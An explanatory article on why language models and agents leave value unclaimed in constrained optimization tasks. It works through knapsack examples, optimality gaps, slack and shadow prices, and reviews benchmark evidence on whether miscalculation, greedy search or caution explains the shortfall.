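# Why capable AI models leave obvious value unclaimed in constrained optimization tasks

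## What counts as leaving value unclaimed?

Constrained optimization means getting the most out of a limited resource, such as loading the most valuable crates into a van, dividing a grant among projects, or making a program as fast as possible by the end of the day. People now give many such tasks to large language models, and to agents built on those models that run code and experiments for hours. The model's answer often follows every rule but could be improved using only the resources it left unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on two benchmarks of long engineering tasks used only about 60 to 65% of the time they had.

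An unused remainder is not always a mistake. The last gap in the van may be too small for any crate, and a van packed to the roof may still hold the wrong crates. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms from optimization theory, and one small example covers most of them.

### A knapsack with five items

In the knapsack problem, the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit, given each item's weight and value. Total value is the *objective*, the quantity to maximize, and the weight limit is a *constraint*. Suppose the limit is 50 and the items are A (weight 10, value 60), B (20, 100), C (30, 120), D (5, 10) and E (20, 30). Items can't be split.

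A *feasible solution* satisfies every constraint, even if it is a poor solution. The selection {A, B} is feasible, with a weight of 30 and a value of 160. It leaves 20 units of capacity unused, and this unused capacity is called *slack*. Either D or E would still fit, but not both, because together they weigh 25. The selection therefore has *avoidable slack*, which is slack that could still be used to add value.

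The best selection is {B, C}, which fills the bag and is worth 220. The *optimality gap* of any other selection is the difference between its value and the best value, divided by the best value. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as (f(x) − f(x*)) / |f(x*)|, where f(x) is the solution's value and f(x*) is the best possible value, with the sign reversed for maximization. For {A, B}, the gap is (220 − 160) / 220, or about 27%.

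| Selection | Weight | Slack | Does anything left out still fit? | Value | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 30 | 20 | yes, D or E | 160 | 27% |
| {A, B, D} | 35 | 15 | no | 170 | 23% |
| {A, B, E} | 50 | 0 | no | 190 | 14% |
| {A, D, E} | 35 | 15 | no | 100 | 55% |
| {C, E} | 50 | 0 | no | 150 | 32% |
| {B, C} | 50 | 0 | no | 220 | 0% |

The selection {C, E} uses all the capacity but is worth less than {A, B}, which leaves 20 units unused. The whole loss from {C, E} is *misallocation*, meaning that capacity was used for the wrong items. Most poor answers both leave capacity unused and misallocate it. For example, {A, B} loses 60 points. Adding E recovers 30 of them, but recovering the other 30 requires removing A to make room for C.

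The best answer also doesn't have to use all the capacity. With a capacity of 52, {B, C} is still the best choice, but it leaves 2 units unused because every weight in the example is a multiple of 5. Slack, which is measured in units of the resource, is therefore not interchangeable with lost value, which is measured in units of the objective.

Real agents can lose most of the available value by misallocating their budget. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) asked five language models to find the best of 160,000 candidate proteins in simulated laboratory campaigns of 60 measurements each. The measurements were noisy, so repeating one had some use, but each repeat left one fewer for new candidates. On one set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 used 96% of its measurements on candidates it had already chosen and tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Its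 final picks averaged 0.84 on a scale where the best candidate scores 8.76. A simple scripted rule that had the same budget and rarely repeated a measurement averaged 6.09. Counting leftover measurements would not have revealed this failure.

### A test for avoidable slack

Nobody needs to know the best answer in order to check for avoidable slack. Ciccarelli, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion-wise extremal knapsack problems are (mostly) hard to approximate*, state the test as a lemma: no excluded item fits exactly when the lightest excluded item does not fit. The reasoning takes one line, since anything heavier than an item that does not fit will not fit either. For {A, B} the lightest excluded item is D, which weighs 5 against 20 units of slack, so the selection fails. For {A, B, D} it is E, which weighs 20 against 15, so the selection passes. (The test assumes that weight is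 the only constraint and that every item is worth something. With a second limit, on volume say, each excluded item needs its own check.)

Producing an answer that passes is about as easy. It is enough to go through the items once, in any order, and add each one that fits. The remaining capacity only shrinks, so an item that did not fit at its turn cannot fit at the end.

Passing the test guarantees little about value, however, because the test detects one specific oversight and does not rank answers. In the example, seven selections pass, with values from 100 to 220. Ciccarelli and colleagues study this weakness through the Lazy Bureaucrat Problem, a scheduling puzzle in which a worker wants to do as little as possible but may not sit idle while some job could still be finished in time. The counterpart here is {A, D, E}, which leaves no room for another item but has less than half of the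 value the bag could hold. It passes the test, while {A, B}, worth 60 points more, fails.

Finding the optimum is much harder. Five items allow 32 selections, few enough to list by hand, but fifty allow more than a million billion. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. It is only weakly NP-hard, because dynamic programming solves it exactly and efficiently when the numbers are small. The method considers the items one at a time and keeps a table of the best value for every capacity from 0 up to the limit. The entry for item i and capacity w is the larger of the best value without item i and the value of item i plus the best value the earlier items can achieve in the remaining capacity. With n items and capacity c, this takes roughly n × c steps, or about 250 in the example. A computer does this almost instantly,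 but a model that reasons in words and cannot run code must search another way.

Based on this contrast, value is obvious when one subtraction and one comparison are enough to find it. The 30 points that E would add to {A, B} are obvious in this sense, but the 30 points between {A, B, E} and {B, C} are not. Reaching those means removing two items and inserting a third, and nothing about {A, B, E} by itself shows that the exchange exists. A packer who always takes the densest item that fits can miss even the obvious value. D offers more value per unit of weight than E (2 against 1.5), so this packer will add D, find that E no longer fits, and finish at 170 instead of 190.

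On larger problems, too, much of the value is easy to reach and the rest is hard. ConstraintBench contains 200 planning problems from ten areas of business, such as scheduling, vehicle routing and portfolio choice, each with a solution that a commercial solver has proved optimal. Tso and colleagues gave them to six models from early 2026, without a solver. The answers that broke no constraint averaged 89 to 96% of the best value, yet no model produced a feasible answer within 0.1% of the best on more than 30.5% of the tasks. They warn against reading the high averages as skill, because a model that has found any feasible solution can often get to 90 or 95% of the optimum without much trouble, and the hard part is the subtle trade-offs needed for the last few percent. A 5% gap may therefore reflect improvements that take a lot of difficult search to find, or just a single omitted item.

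### Three kinds of budget

The knapsack's capacity is set by the problem, but an agent also has resources of its own, such as time, to use in finding an answer. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as a learned function from a context to an output. An *agent* wraps one or more calls to a model in a process that acts, observes the results, and continues or stops. The *harness* is the software that makes this possible by controlling what input the model receives, which tools it can call, when checks run, and when the run may end. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, testing "an agent" always means testing the harness and the model together. So when a run ends with hours to spare, the model alone may not be responsible, because some harnesses let the run end when the model stops and others instruct it to keep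 working.

**Capacity inside the problem** is a limit that a feasible solution cannot exceed, such as the weight limit of a bag, the floor space of a warehouse, or the hours on a staff rota. The answer shows how much capacity is left unused, and for a knapsack, the test above determines whether that leftover was avoidable.

Some tasks give the agent a budget of trials or money. In black-box optimization, where the agent searches for the best input to a function it can learn about only by trying inputs, the budget is a number of evaluations. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent submits a candidate, observes the score, and picks the next one until the budget runs out. Under this rule no evaluations are left over, so any avoidable loss must come from choosing the wrong candidates.

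*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test on 68 open mathematical conjectures, set its budget in dollars, with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and ran to the limit on the other 66 without a verified result, so a model can spend its whole budget and produce no value. The harness also mistakenly metered the model's spending at another model's prices, which were about half the true ones, so the attempts that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572. The model had paced its work to the metered figure. An agent can respond only to its *declared budget*, the amount it is told it may use, which may differ from the real budget.

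**Working time or tokens.** Tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, are the usual measure of how much computing a run uses. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours and no pass mark, so the agent has to judge whether more work is worthwhile. Average use of the time limit ranged from 8% for the model Inkling to 95% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In 91% of attempts, the agent ended the run itself by handing in a final submission.

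The three budgets are easy to confuse because using more of one can help a model make better use of another. A model that answers {A, B} has left capacity unused, and very likely tokens too, since a few more would have been enough for the comparison with D. The lightest-item test has no equivalent for time, so evidence that another hour would have helped has to come from runs that did continue.

The optimality gap also needs a substitute on these long tasks, because nobody knows how fast a program could run or how cheap a building could be. Zheng and colleagues use *headroom*, the distance from a run's best score to a reference level that other runs on the same task show to be reachable. In one analysis, they set that level at the 75th percentile of other models' final scores. Cole and colleagues instead set a ceiling for each task. Six of their ceilings are exact answers, and the rest are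 engineering bounds, reference solutions, margins above the best known result or targets chosen by the task writers. They acknowledge that some may be unreachable and others beatable. The best model in their study, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6% of the way from the starting solution to the ceiling. The remaining distance, about 45 points, is a rougher estimate of the room for improvement than the 27% gap of {A, B}.

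### When it is right to leave something unused

One good reason to leave some of a resource unused is that more of it would add no value. The *shadow price* of a resource is the extra value from one more unit of it. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* describe it as the price a firm would be willing to pay for an additional unit of a raw material.

*pyoptexplain* (2026), which describes a software library for explaining optimization results, gives the example of a factory that earns 40 on each chair and 30 on each table. A chair takes 2 units of labour and 1 of material, and a table takes 1 of labour and 2 of material. The factory has 100 units of labour and 80 of material. The best plan is to make 40 chairs and 20 tables, for a profit of 2,200. This plan uses up both resources, and both have positive shadow prices of about 16.67 for labour and 6.67 for material.

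Those prices hold only locally. As material becomes more plentiful, the best plan shifts from chairs towards tables, until at 200 units of material the factory makes only tables, 100 of them. Labour is then the only bottleneck, so a factory with 250 units of material should leave 50 unused, and the shadow price of material is zero. *Convex Optimization* gives the general rule, known as complementary slackness, that at the optimum any constraint with slack has a multiplier (the mathematical form of the shadow price) of zero.

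The rule depends on a condition called strong duality, which usually holds when resources and products are finely divisible but can fail when they come in lumps. For indivisible choices, then, a leftover is weak evidence about what the resource is worth. In the knapsack example, the best selection at a capacity of 54 is still {B, C}, which leaves 4 units unused, yet a 55th unit would let D in and add 10. At a capacity of 50, the bag is full, but one more unit would add nothing.

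Shadow prices also describe misallocation exactly when a budget does divide smoothly. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies how to split money among the phases of an agent's work, such as planning, writing and revising a program. If each phase has diminishing returns, the best split makes the last dollar bring the same gain in every phase that receives money, and that gain is the budget's shadow price. If the gains differ, moving a dollar to a phase where it brings a larger gain improves the result without changing total spending.

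Another reason to leave something unused is that the remainder has value of its own. Suppose that knapsack capacity costs rent, at 4 per unit used. The best selection so far, {B, C}, now nets 220 − 200 = 20, while {A, B} nets 160 − 120 = 40, more than any other selection. {A, B} looked careless before, but it is optimal at any rent between 3 and 5 per unit. Only the objective has changed, so judging that value was left unclaimed always assumes that the unused part was free to use.

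A model that scores lower but costs less to run may not be leaving value unclaimed. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% at an average cost of $235 per attempt, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 41.2% at $52, with widely overlapping margins of error. The benchmark scores only the quality of the result, but a customer might well prefer the cheaper run.

Search uses resources, and at some point further search is no longer worth them. Zheng and colleagues formalize this with a stopping model. Each further step of work carries a penalty c, produces a new best result with probability π, and raises the score by μ on average when it does. Continuing is right whenever π × μ exceeds c. A one-in-ten chance of a 14-point jump is worth 1.4 points, which justifies any step with a smaller penalty. Stopping is right once the product would not exceed c even for a run that had just improved. In the model, μ grows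 with headroom, so an extra hour can be worthwhile for a run that lags but not for one near the ceiling. Cole and colleagues report that on two of their tasks, one more hour beyond the full limit added only half a point, although the runs were still far below the ceiling.

### Candidate explanations

None of these reasons applies to {A, B} when there is spare capacity, the items are in plain view and the check takes one comparison. Such answers, and similar behavior in long-running work, have several possible explanations. The model may miscalculate, adding up weights wrongly or losing track of how the constraints interact, and so never see the better answer. It may be cautious and keep a margin against breaking a constraint. It may put its budget into the wrong items, experiments or phases of work. An agent may treat delivering a piece of work as the end of the job, however much time remains.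 It may misjudge how much budget it has or how much it has already used. It may be satisficing, which means stopping the search once an option meets some threshold. Or the restraint may be desirable, as in proposals for mild optimization, which would have AI systems pursue a goal well without pushing it to the extreme.

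## Do models miss value because they miscalculate?

Models might stop at {A, B} because they add up the weights wrongly and count the bag as full when it still has room. If so, a calculator would fix the problem. Models do make such errors. But miscounting should overfill the bag about as often as it leaves room unused, so comparing how often each happens would test this explanation.

### How far models fall short on solved problems

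The six models in the ConstraintBench study gave 1,200 answers, 120 in each of the ten domains. Tso and colleagues had a language model write the scenarios. A facility location task, for example, lists car dealerships and possible parts warehouses, with positions, capacities and costs, along with rules such as a ban on operating two particular sites together. The model has one attempt, without feedback, to find the cheapest way to supply every dealership. A program then checks every constraint and recomputes the objective from the model's decisions.

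GPT-5.2-pro gave the most feasible answers, on 65.0% of the tasks, and also the most optimal ones (within 0.1% of the best value). Claude Opus 4.6 gave feasible answers on only 49.0%, but these came closest to the optimum on average. Results varied far more between domains than between models:

| Domain | Goal | Feasible answers (of 120) | Optimal answers | Median gap of feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
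| Facility location | lowest cost | 102 | 0 | 9.41% |
| Production mix | highest profit | 100 | 68 | 0.03% |
| Order fulfillment | lowest cost | 95 | 13 | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | earliest finish | 92 | 41 | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | lowest cost | 85 | 51 | 0.00% |
| Portfolio choice | highest return | 80 | 12 | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | shortest distance | 50 | 0 | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | fewest bins or lowest cost | 32 | 17 | 0.00% |
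| Project planning | shortest duration | 10 | 3 | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | lowest cost | 1 | 0 | 7.04% |

In facility location, 85% of the answers were feasible but none was optimal. GPT-5.2-pro satisfied every constraint on all 20 tasks, yet no model came closer than 0.80% above the minimum cost. In bin packing, only 32 answers were feasible, but 17 of those were optimal. The objective explains part of this difference. Bins can only be added whole, so a packing that misses the minimum number usually misses it by a wide margin, and no bin-packing answer was between 0.1% and 1% above the optimum. Selection explains another part, because GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5.2 together produced 24 of the 32 feasible packings, probably on the easier tasks.

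These figures are optimality gaps. Tso and colleagues did not measure slack, or unused capacity, and the ten domains do not include the knapsack problem. Slack would reduce value most directly in production mix, where idle machine hours mean fewer products to sell, and in portfolio choice, where uninvested money earns nothing. In job-shop scheduling, it would appear as machines sitting idle while jobs wait. In the cost-minimizing domains, slack is harmless unless it adds to the plan's cost, as an unnecessary warehouse or bin would.

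Production mix therefore comes closest to testing for avoidable slack, and models did well on it. Of the 100 feasible plans, 96 came within 5% of the best profit, so any capacity they left unused was rarely worth much. The share of production tasks on which the model found the optimum also rose from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 85% for its successor, Opus 4.6.

In ConstraintBench, each model reported the value of its own answer, and the figure was wrong in 150 of the 1,200 cases, with a median error of 4 to 21% depending on the model. Some of these errors came from confusing units, and a wrong total did not always mean a wrong decision. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro chose a correct assignment and then reported 2.3 times its true value. By comparison, 442 answers were feasible but not optimal. Wrong totals are therefore common, but not common enough to account for the lost value unless the models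 made many more arithmetic errors during the search that did not show up in the final figure.

### The same numbers in different words

In an earlier test, *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) gave four models the knapsack problem itself and two other classic hard problems. These were graph coloring (color the points of a network with as few colors as possible, so that no two connected points share a color) and the traveling salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a set of cities). Each problem instance appeared in textbook form and as three everyday scenarios with the same underlying structure. The knapsack problem became choosing among customers' offers at a lemonade stand, planning a day of sightseeing in Paris, or budgeting for party decorations. Every version also had an inverted counterpart of equal difficulty. In the inverted knapsack,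 the chosen items must weigh at least a given amount and be worth as little as possible.

A model whose only weakness was arithmetic should do equally well however a problem is disguised. GPT-4o nearly did on the knapsack problem. When told to reason step by step, it found the optimum for 48.0% of the textbook instances and about 46% of the disguised ones. But inverting graph coloring, which involves no sums, cut its success from 60.7% to 1.3%. Disguising the traveling salesman problem lowered its success from 86.0% to about 49%, even when it wrote code for a solver that did all the calculating. In both cases, GPT-4o lost value by misreading the problem.

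Duchnowski and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that standard models partly reproduce solutions from their training data. The two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, did not consistently do better with textbook wording, but their success rates still varied by more than 20 percentage points between some versions of the same problem.

### What a solver changes

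Writing solver code raised GPT-4o's success on the textbook knapsack problem from 48.0% to 89.3%. A larger and more recent comparison, *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), used 300 problems from the scheduling literature, each rewritten as ordinary prose. The goal in each was to finish all the work as early as possible. Thirteen models wrote schedules directly and also wrote code for a solver. Four smaller models used a third method, in which they described the problem in a small formal language and a fixed program translated the description for the solver.

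The newest model was GPT-5.5, from April 2026, which is newer than any model in the ConstraintBench study but older than the GPT-6 models that ran OWE-Bench. The table shows five of the models, with the median gap of each model's feasible schedules in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer: feasible (gap) | Solver code: feasible (gap) | Formal language: feasible (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% (36.7%) | 53.3% (0.0%) | not tested |
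| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% (16.7%) | 51.7% (0.0%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% (18.3%) | 56.7% (0.0%) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% (395.8%) | 21.7% (2.6%) | 55.3% (0.0%) |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3% (111.2%) | 7.0% (0.0%) | 28.3% (0.0%) |

Direct answers were poor even when feasible. A typical feasible schedule from GPT-5.5 took about a third longer than the best known one, and one from Qwen3.5-27B took almost five times as long. All these schedules contain roughly the same amount of work, so the longest must leave machines or crews idle most of the time, and this unused capacity is the lost value.

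With solver code, the gaps almost vanished, while the share of feasible schedules rose for ten models and fell for three. The solver made GPT-5.5's valid schedules much better but did not produce more of them. If a model leaves a constraint out of its code, the solver optimizes without it and may return a schedule that violates it. Smaller models also wrote code that did not run. Of Qwen3.5-27B's attempts with solver code, 62.7% failed before producing a schedule that could be checked.

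The formal language reduced that figure to 16.0% by giving the model fewer decisions to get wrong. It has only seven kinds of statement, for example that one task comes before another or that a machine handles one job at a time. The translating program chooses all the variables and encodings. Using this language, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) matched the best results of far larger ones.

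However, a solver does the arithmetic as well as the search. Claude Opus 4.6 evidently understood more than half of these problems but could solve fewer than one in twenty by itself, and this comparison cannot show whether it failed because of its arithmetic or its search.

### Totals that drift

Experiments that require no search for a solution show how reliably models add. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word and must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task requires no planning or recall of facts from training.

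Models were much more accurate at lookup or addition alone than at doing both while keeping a running total. All but the smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But when models had to report each total without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Longer runs would fail more often even if accuracy per step stayed constant. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of n steps contains no error with probability pⁿ. Half of all runs have failed after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 14 when p is 0.95. The models' success rate fell faster than this because their accuracy per step also dropped as the run went on.

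To find the reason, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They scored each new turn on whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

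A later experiment measured adding and counting separately within a single task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one by one, again without reasoning. For each record, the model wrote the sum of two numbers and a running count of the records. The count was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count was wrong on 5,072 of the 8,000 lines, with errors in all 20 runs. The error rate on the local work, which included the two-number sums, stayed below 1%.

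Wrong counts also persisted. When Serval secretly raised one count by 10, the model continued from the false number in every run. When it was given a written reminder of the true count before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. The reminder came from a program that already had the true count, so an agent would need an equally reliable place to store its totals.

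*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a model on a task where tools did all the arithmetic. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The tools calculated exactly, so the model only had to pass four large numbers correctly from call to call. On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right, and another 71 runs stopped, looped or broke off without producing one. In the runs that went wrong, the first error came when the model passed a tool a wrong number, most often after moving the four numbers into their new positions.

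Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model. Taking a majority vote over three attempts removed most of the second copy's arithmetic errors. Correcting the rest still did not fix a run in which the first copy had passed on a wrong number. The models' main weakness in all these tasks is therefore in tracking the current state, more than in addition.

Reasoning before answering fixes much of this. In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could chain in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models they tried got beyond six without written reasoning, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. In the MD5 task, success collapsed when Pai and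 Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Asking a model to recheck its total at each turn helped much less, partly because models also made errors while rechecking.

Totaling any one selection from a 24-item knapsack, the largest size that Duchnowski and colleagues used, takes at most 23 additions, which a 2025 reasoning model can easily do. Comparing 50 selections of a dozen items each would take about 550 additions, more than any of the tested models except GPT-5 could chain reliably. But each selection starts a fresh sum, so an error in one need not affect the next.

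### Which side of the limit the errors fall on

Suppose that a partly filled bag has room for r more units, and the model considers an item of weight w. It packs the item if it believes that there is room, that is, if r + e is at least w, where e is the error in its estimate. Two kinds of mistake are possible:

- The item fits (r ≥ w), but the model underestimates the room and leaves the item out.
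- The item does not fit (r < w), but the model overestimates the room and packs it anyway.

If a model is as likely to overestimate the remaining room as to underestimate it, and items that just fit are about as common as items that just don't, miscounting should produce about one overfilled bag for every bag with a missed item. In the five-item example, {A, B} leaves 20 units of room. The model would have to underestimate that room by more than 15 units to leave out D, which weighs 5. An overestimate of the same size would make C appear to fit, and adding C would bring the bag to 60, 10 over the limit.

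ConstraintBench supports this less than its 553 infeasible answers out of 1,200 might suggest, because few of the broken constraints were limits on a resource. Tso and colleagues sorted all 4,314 violations. Of these, 2,758 came from project planning and crew assignment, where models misunderstood the structure of the problem and, for instance, gave tasks less time than they needed. Another 691 were in bin packing, mostly because models put items into bins that did not exist. A further 615 broke specific rules, such as delivery windows or rest periods between shifts.

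Only 105 violations, or 2.4%, concerned budgets and thresholds. Most of these came from facility location plans that opened slightly too many sites for the budget. These near misses look like genuine miscounts, and they are rare. (A single answer can break many constraints, so the percentages describe violations and not answers.)

The knapsack results allow a cleaner comparison, because capacity is the only constraint and an invalid selection is one that weighs too much. Duchnowski and colleagues report these outcomes for GPT-4o on the textbook version:

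| How GPT-4o answered | Optimal | Valid but not optimal | Overweight | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, after seeing one solved example | 22.7% | 68.0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| After reasoning step by step | 48.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

If models overcount weight as often as they undercount it, the share of overweight answers is also a rough estimate of how often a miscount made the model leave out an item that fitted, about 9% of the immediate answers and 2% of the reasoned ones. Miscounting would then account for roughly one in seven of the valid but suboptimal immediate answers and one in twenty-two of the reasoned ones, so the rest must have another cause. These figures don't separate answers with avoidable slack from those that filled the bag with the wrong items, because both are counted in the same column.

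One objection is that models may check only whether their final selection exceeds the limit. That check would catch an overweight bag but not an item that could have been added, so more answers would end up under the limit than over it, even if miscalculations were equally likely in both directions. This could explain some of the second row. It is a less natural explanation for the first, where GPT-4o gave its selection without any written working.

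In the inverted knapsack, the selection must reach a minimum weight. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it fell short of the minimum in 49.3% of cases. A model that kept a safety margin would have erred towards too much weight. GPT-4o seems instead to have chosen too few items whether the limit was a minimum or a maximum, although it may sometimes have misread "at least" as "at most", which would produce the same result. With step-by-step reasoning, the share that fell short dropped to 5.3%.

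### Greedy choices and short searches

A selection can also be poor when the arithmetic is correct. In the five-item example, always taking the densest item that fits gives a total 50 points below the optimum, with no arithmetic error. On Duchnowski and colleagues' random textbook knapsack problems, this greedy rule found the optimum 75.3% of the time, far more often than GPT-4o did.

Duchnowski and colleagues then built a second set of knapsacks, similar in size to the first, from instances on which the greedy rule fails. These did not require longer sums, and GPT-4o's success with solver code hardly changed (92.0%, against 89.3%). But its success when working step by step fell from 48.0% to 18.0%. Overweight answers stayed at 2.0%, while valid but suboptimal ones rose from 44.0% to 72.0%. Worse arithmetic would have increased the overweight share too. The results fit a model that mostly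 packs greedily, which is also what Duchnowski and colleagues conclude.

Tso and colleagues give a similar explanation for facility location. They suggest that models open cheap sites and assign customers to nearby ones, which produces a sound plan but never the best one. Finding the best plan requires weighing fixed costs, running costs and capacity against one another across many combinations of sites.

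Reasoning models do search beyond the first plausible selection, but the search uses many tokens. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, found the optimum for 28.7% of the random textbook knapsacks and gave an overweight selection for 1.3%. It never gave a valid but inferior selection, though the instances it finished may have been the small ones. For the other 70.0% it gave no usable answer, probably because it ran out of tokens. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's failures across the three problems and found that in 93 of them the model reached the token limit before settling on a solution. R1 had gone through one candidate after another and rechecked each step several times. GPT-4o, by contrast, usually failed by giving a valid answer that was not good enough.

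If models miss value because they choose poorly, training them on choices should help more than training them on arithmetic. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) tested this on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a family of automatically generated tasks called OPT*. In one task, the model fills a knapsack in four moves. During training, a solver calculates the best final value still reachable after each move, and the model's credit for the move is the change in that value.

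In the five-item example, the best reachable value is 220 at the start. Packing A first lowers it to 190, since no selection that contains A is worth more, so the move scores −30. The greedy rule would make this move because A is the densest item, and nothing in the nearly empty bag shows that it was a mistake. Stopping at {A, B} would lose another 30 by leaving out E. The same method can therefore measure the loss from a wrong choice separately from the loss from stopping early.

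Before training, Qwen2.5-3B packed a feasible knapsack in 12.2% of attempts and an optimal one in 0.8%. Training that rewarded only the finished knapsack raised these figures to 24.3% and 2.0%. Training that credited each move and ranked alternative moves against one another raised them to 23.1% and 10.5%. The second method produced about five times as many optimal answers as the first, but no more feasible ones. If better addition explained the difference, the feasible share should have risen too. In a second task, assigning people to roles, the two methods gave almost the same share of optimal answers (9.0% and 9.3%), so crediting each move does not help on every task.

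Astorga and colleagues also trained the same model on mathematics problems and on programming exercises. Neither kind of training changed its scores much on role assignment, scheduling and a logic task in which it had to satisfy as many weighted conditions as possible. Training only on role assignment raised all three scores at every level of difficulty. The mathematics set contained only 500 problems and the training budgets were unequal, so this is weak evidence that mathematical training in general does not carry over to these tasks.

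## Do models hold back out of caution?

A model that adds correctly may still leave part of a limit unused on purpose. This is usually called conservatism, a term that covers three behaviors with different remedies. An agent that buys office equipment on a $10,000 budget can serve as an example.

An agent with a $10,000 budget may stop at $9,500 because its running total could be wrong and the supplier rejects any order over the budget. The unspent $500 is a *safety margin*, which an exact total would make unnecessary. The agent may also turn down a discounted batch of laptops that would probably resell at a profit but might not sell at all. This is *risk aversion*, a preference for a certain amount over a gamble that pays more on average. Exact arithmetic would not change it. Or the agent may leave a good offer unanswered because nobody has told it that it may accept. Explicit permission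 should end this *reluctance to act*, but better odds would not.

### How large a safety margin should be

Suppose a van can carry 100 units, and the model's estimate of a load has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of loads are within 2 units of the estimate. An overloaded plan scores zero, and any other plan scores its planned load. A planned load of x is feasible with probability Φ((100 − x)/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so its expected score is x × Φ((100 − x)/2).

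| Planned load | Chance that the plan is feasible | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0 |
| 98 | 84.1% | 82.5 |
| 96 | 97.7% | 93.8 |
| 95 | 99.4% | 94.4 |
| 92 | over 99.9% | 92.0 |
| 90 | over 99.9% | 90.0 |

Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at a planned load of about 95.1, so leaving about 5% of the van empty is rational. Planning 3 units above that load loses about 12 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for planning 3 units below it, so a model that doesn't know how accurate its estimates are should prefer the larger margin.

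The best margin shrinks as the estimates improve. With a standard deviation of 1, the best planned load is 97.3, and with 0.5 it is 98.5. If the model can check its total exactly, it needs no margin. The best margin also depends on the penalty for an overload. If the model can resubmit a rejected plan, an overload uses up only one attempt, so the model can start near 100 and work down.

We can test the safety-margin explanation by checking whether the slack persists when the model can verify its total. ConstraintBench's many infeasible answers can't show whether the explanation is right, because few of them exceeded a resource limit.

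### Buying on a budget with a reliable checker

A procurement task in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. The agent receives a budget and a menu of deals with exact prices, and has 100 attempts to find the best purchase plan. If a plan exceeds the budget, the software reports that it is infeasible. Otherwise it reports how many workers the equipment would support. Only the best plan counts towards the score, so going over budget only uses up one of the 100 attempts, and the agent has almost no reason to keep a margin. The best plan always uses at least 95% of the budget, so any plan with more than 5% left over is suboptimal.

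The agent has to infer each product's effectiveness from the reports. Products can replace only others in the same category, and the agent needs some from every category. The number of workers supported is the geometric mean of the category totals, with each product weighted by its effectiveness. With three categories, totals of 8, 8 and 8 support 8 workers, while 24, 0 and 0 support none, so an agent can score zero even if it spends everything.

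Fish and colleagues gave this task to eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. On the hardest version, with 100 products in ten categories, Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6% of the best possible result and found the optimum in 8 of 12 problems. GPT-5 averaged 75.6%, o4-mini 60.9% and GPT-4o 9.0%.

The four models that reason before answering generally used more of the budget than the other four, and their plans also stayed within it more often. If the models had differed mainly in caution, those that left more money unspent should have exceeded the budget less often. Differences in accuracy explain the result better, because a less accurate model would leave more unspent and exceed the budget more often even if it chose an ideal margin. In the van example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the best planned load from 97.3 to 95.1 and more than doubles the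 chance of an overload, from 0.3% to 0.8%. So the weaker models may have kept some margin, but they probably differed from the others mainly in how well they could calculate.

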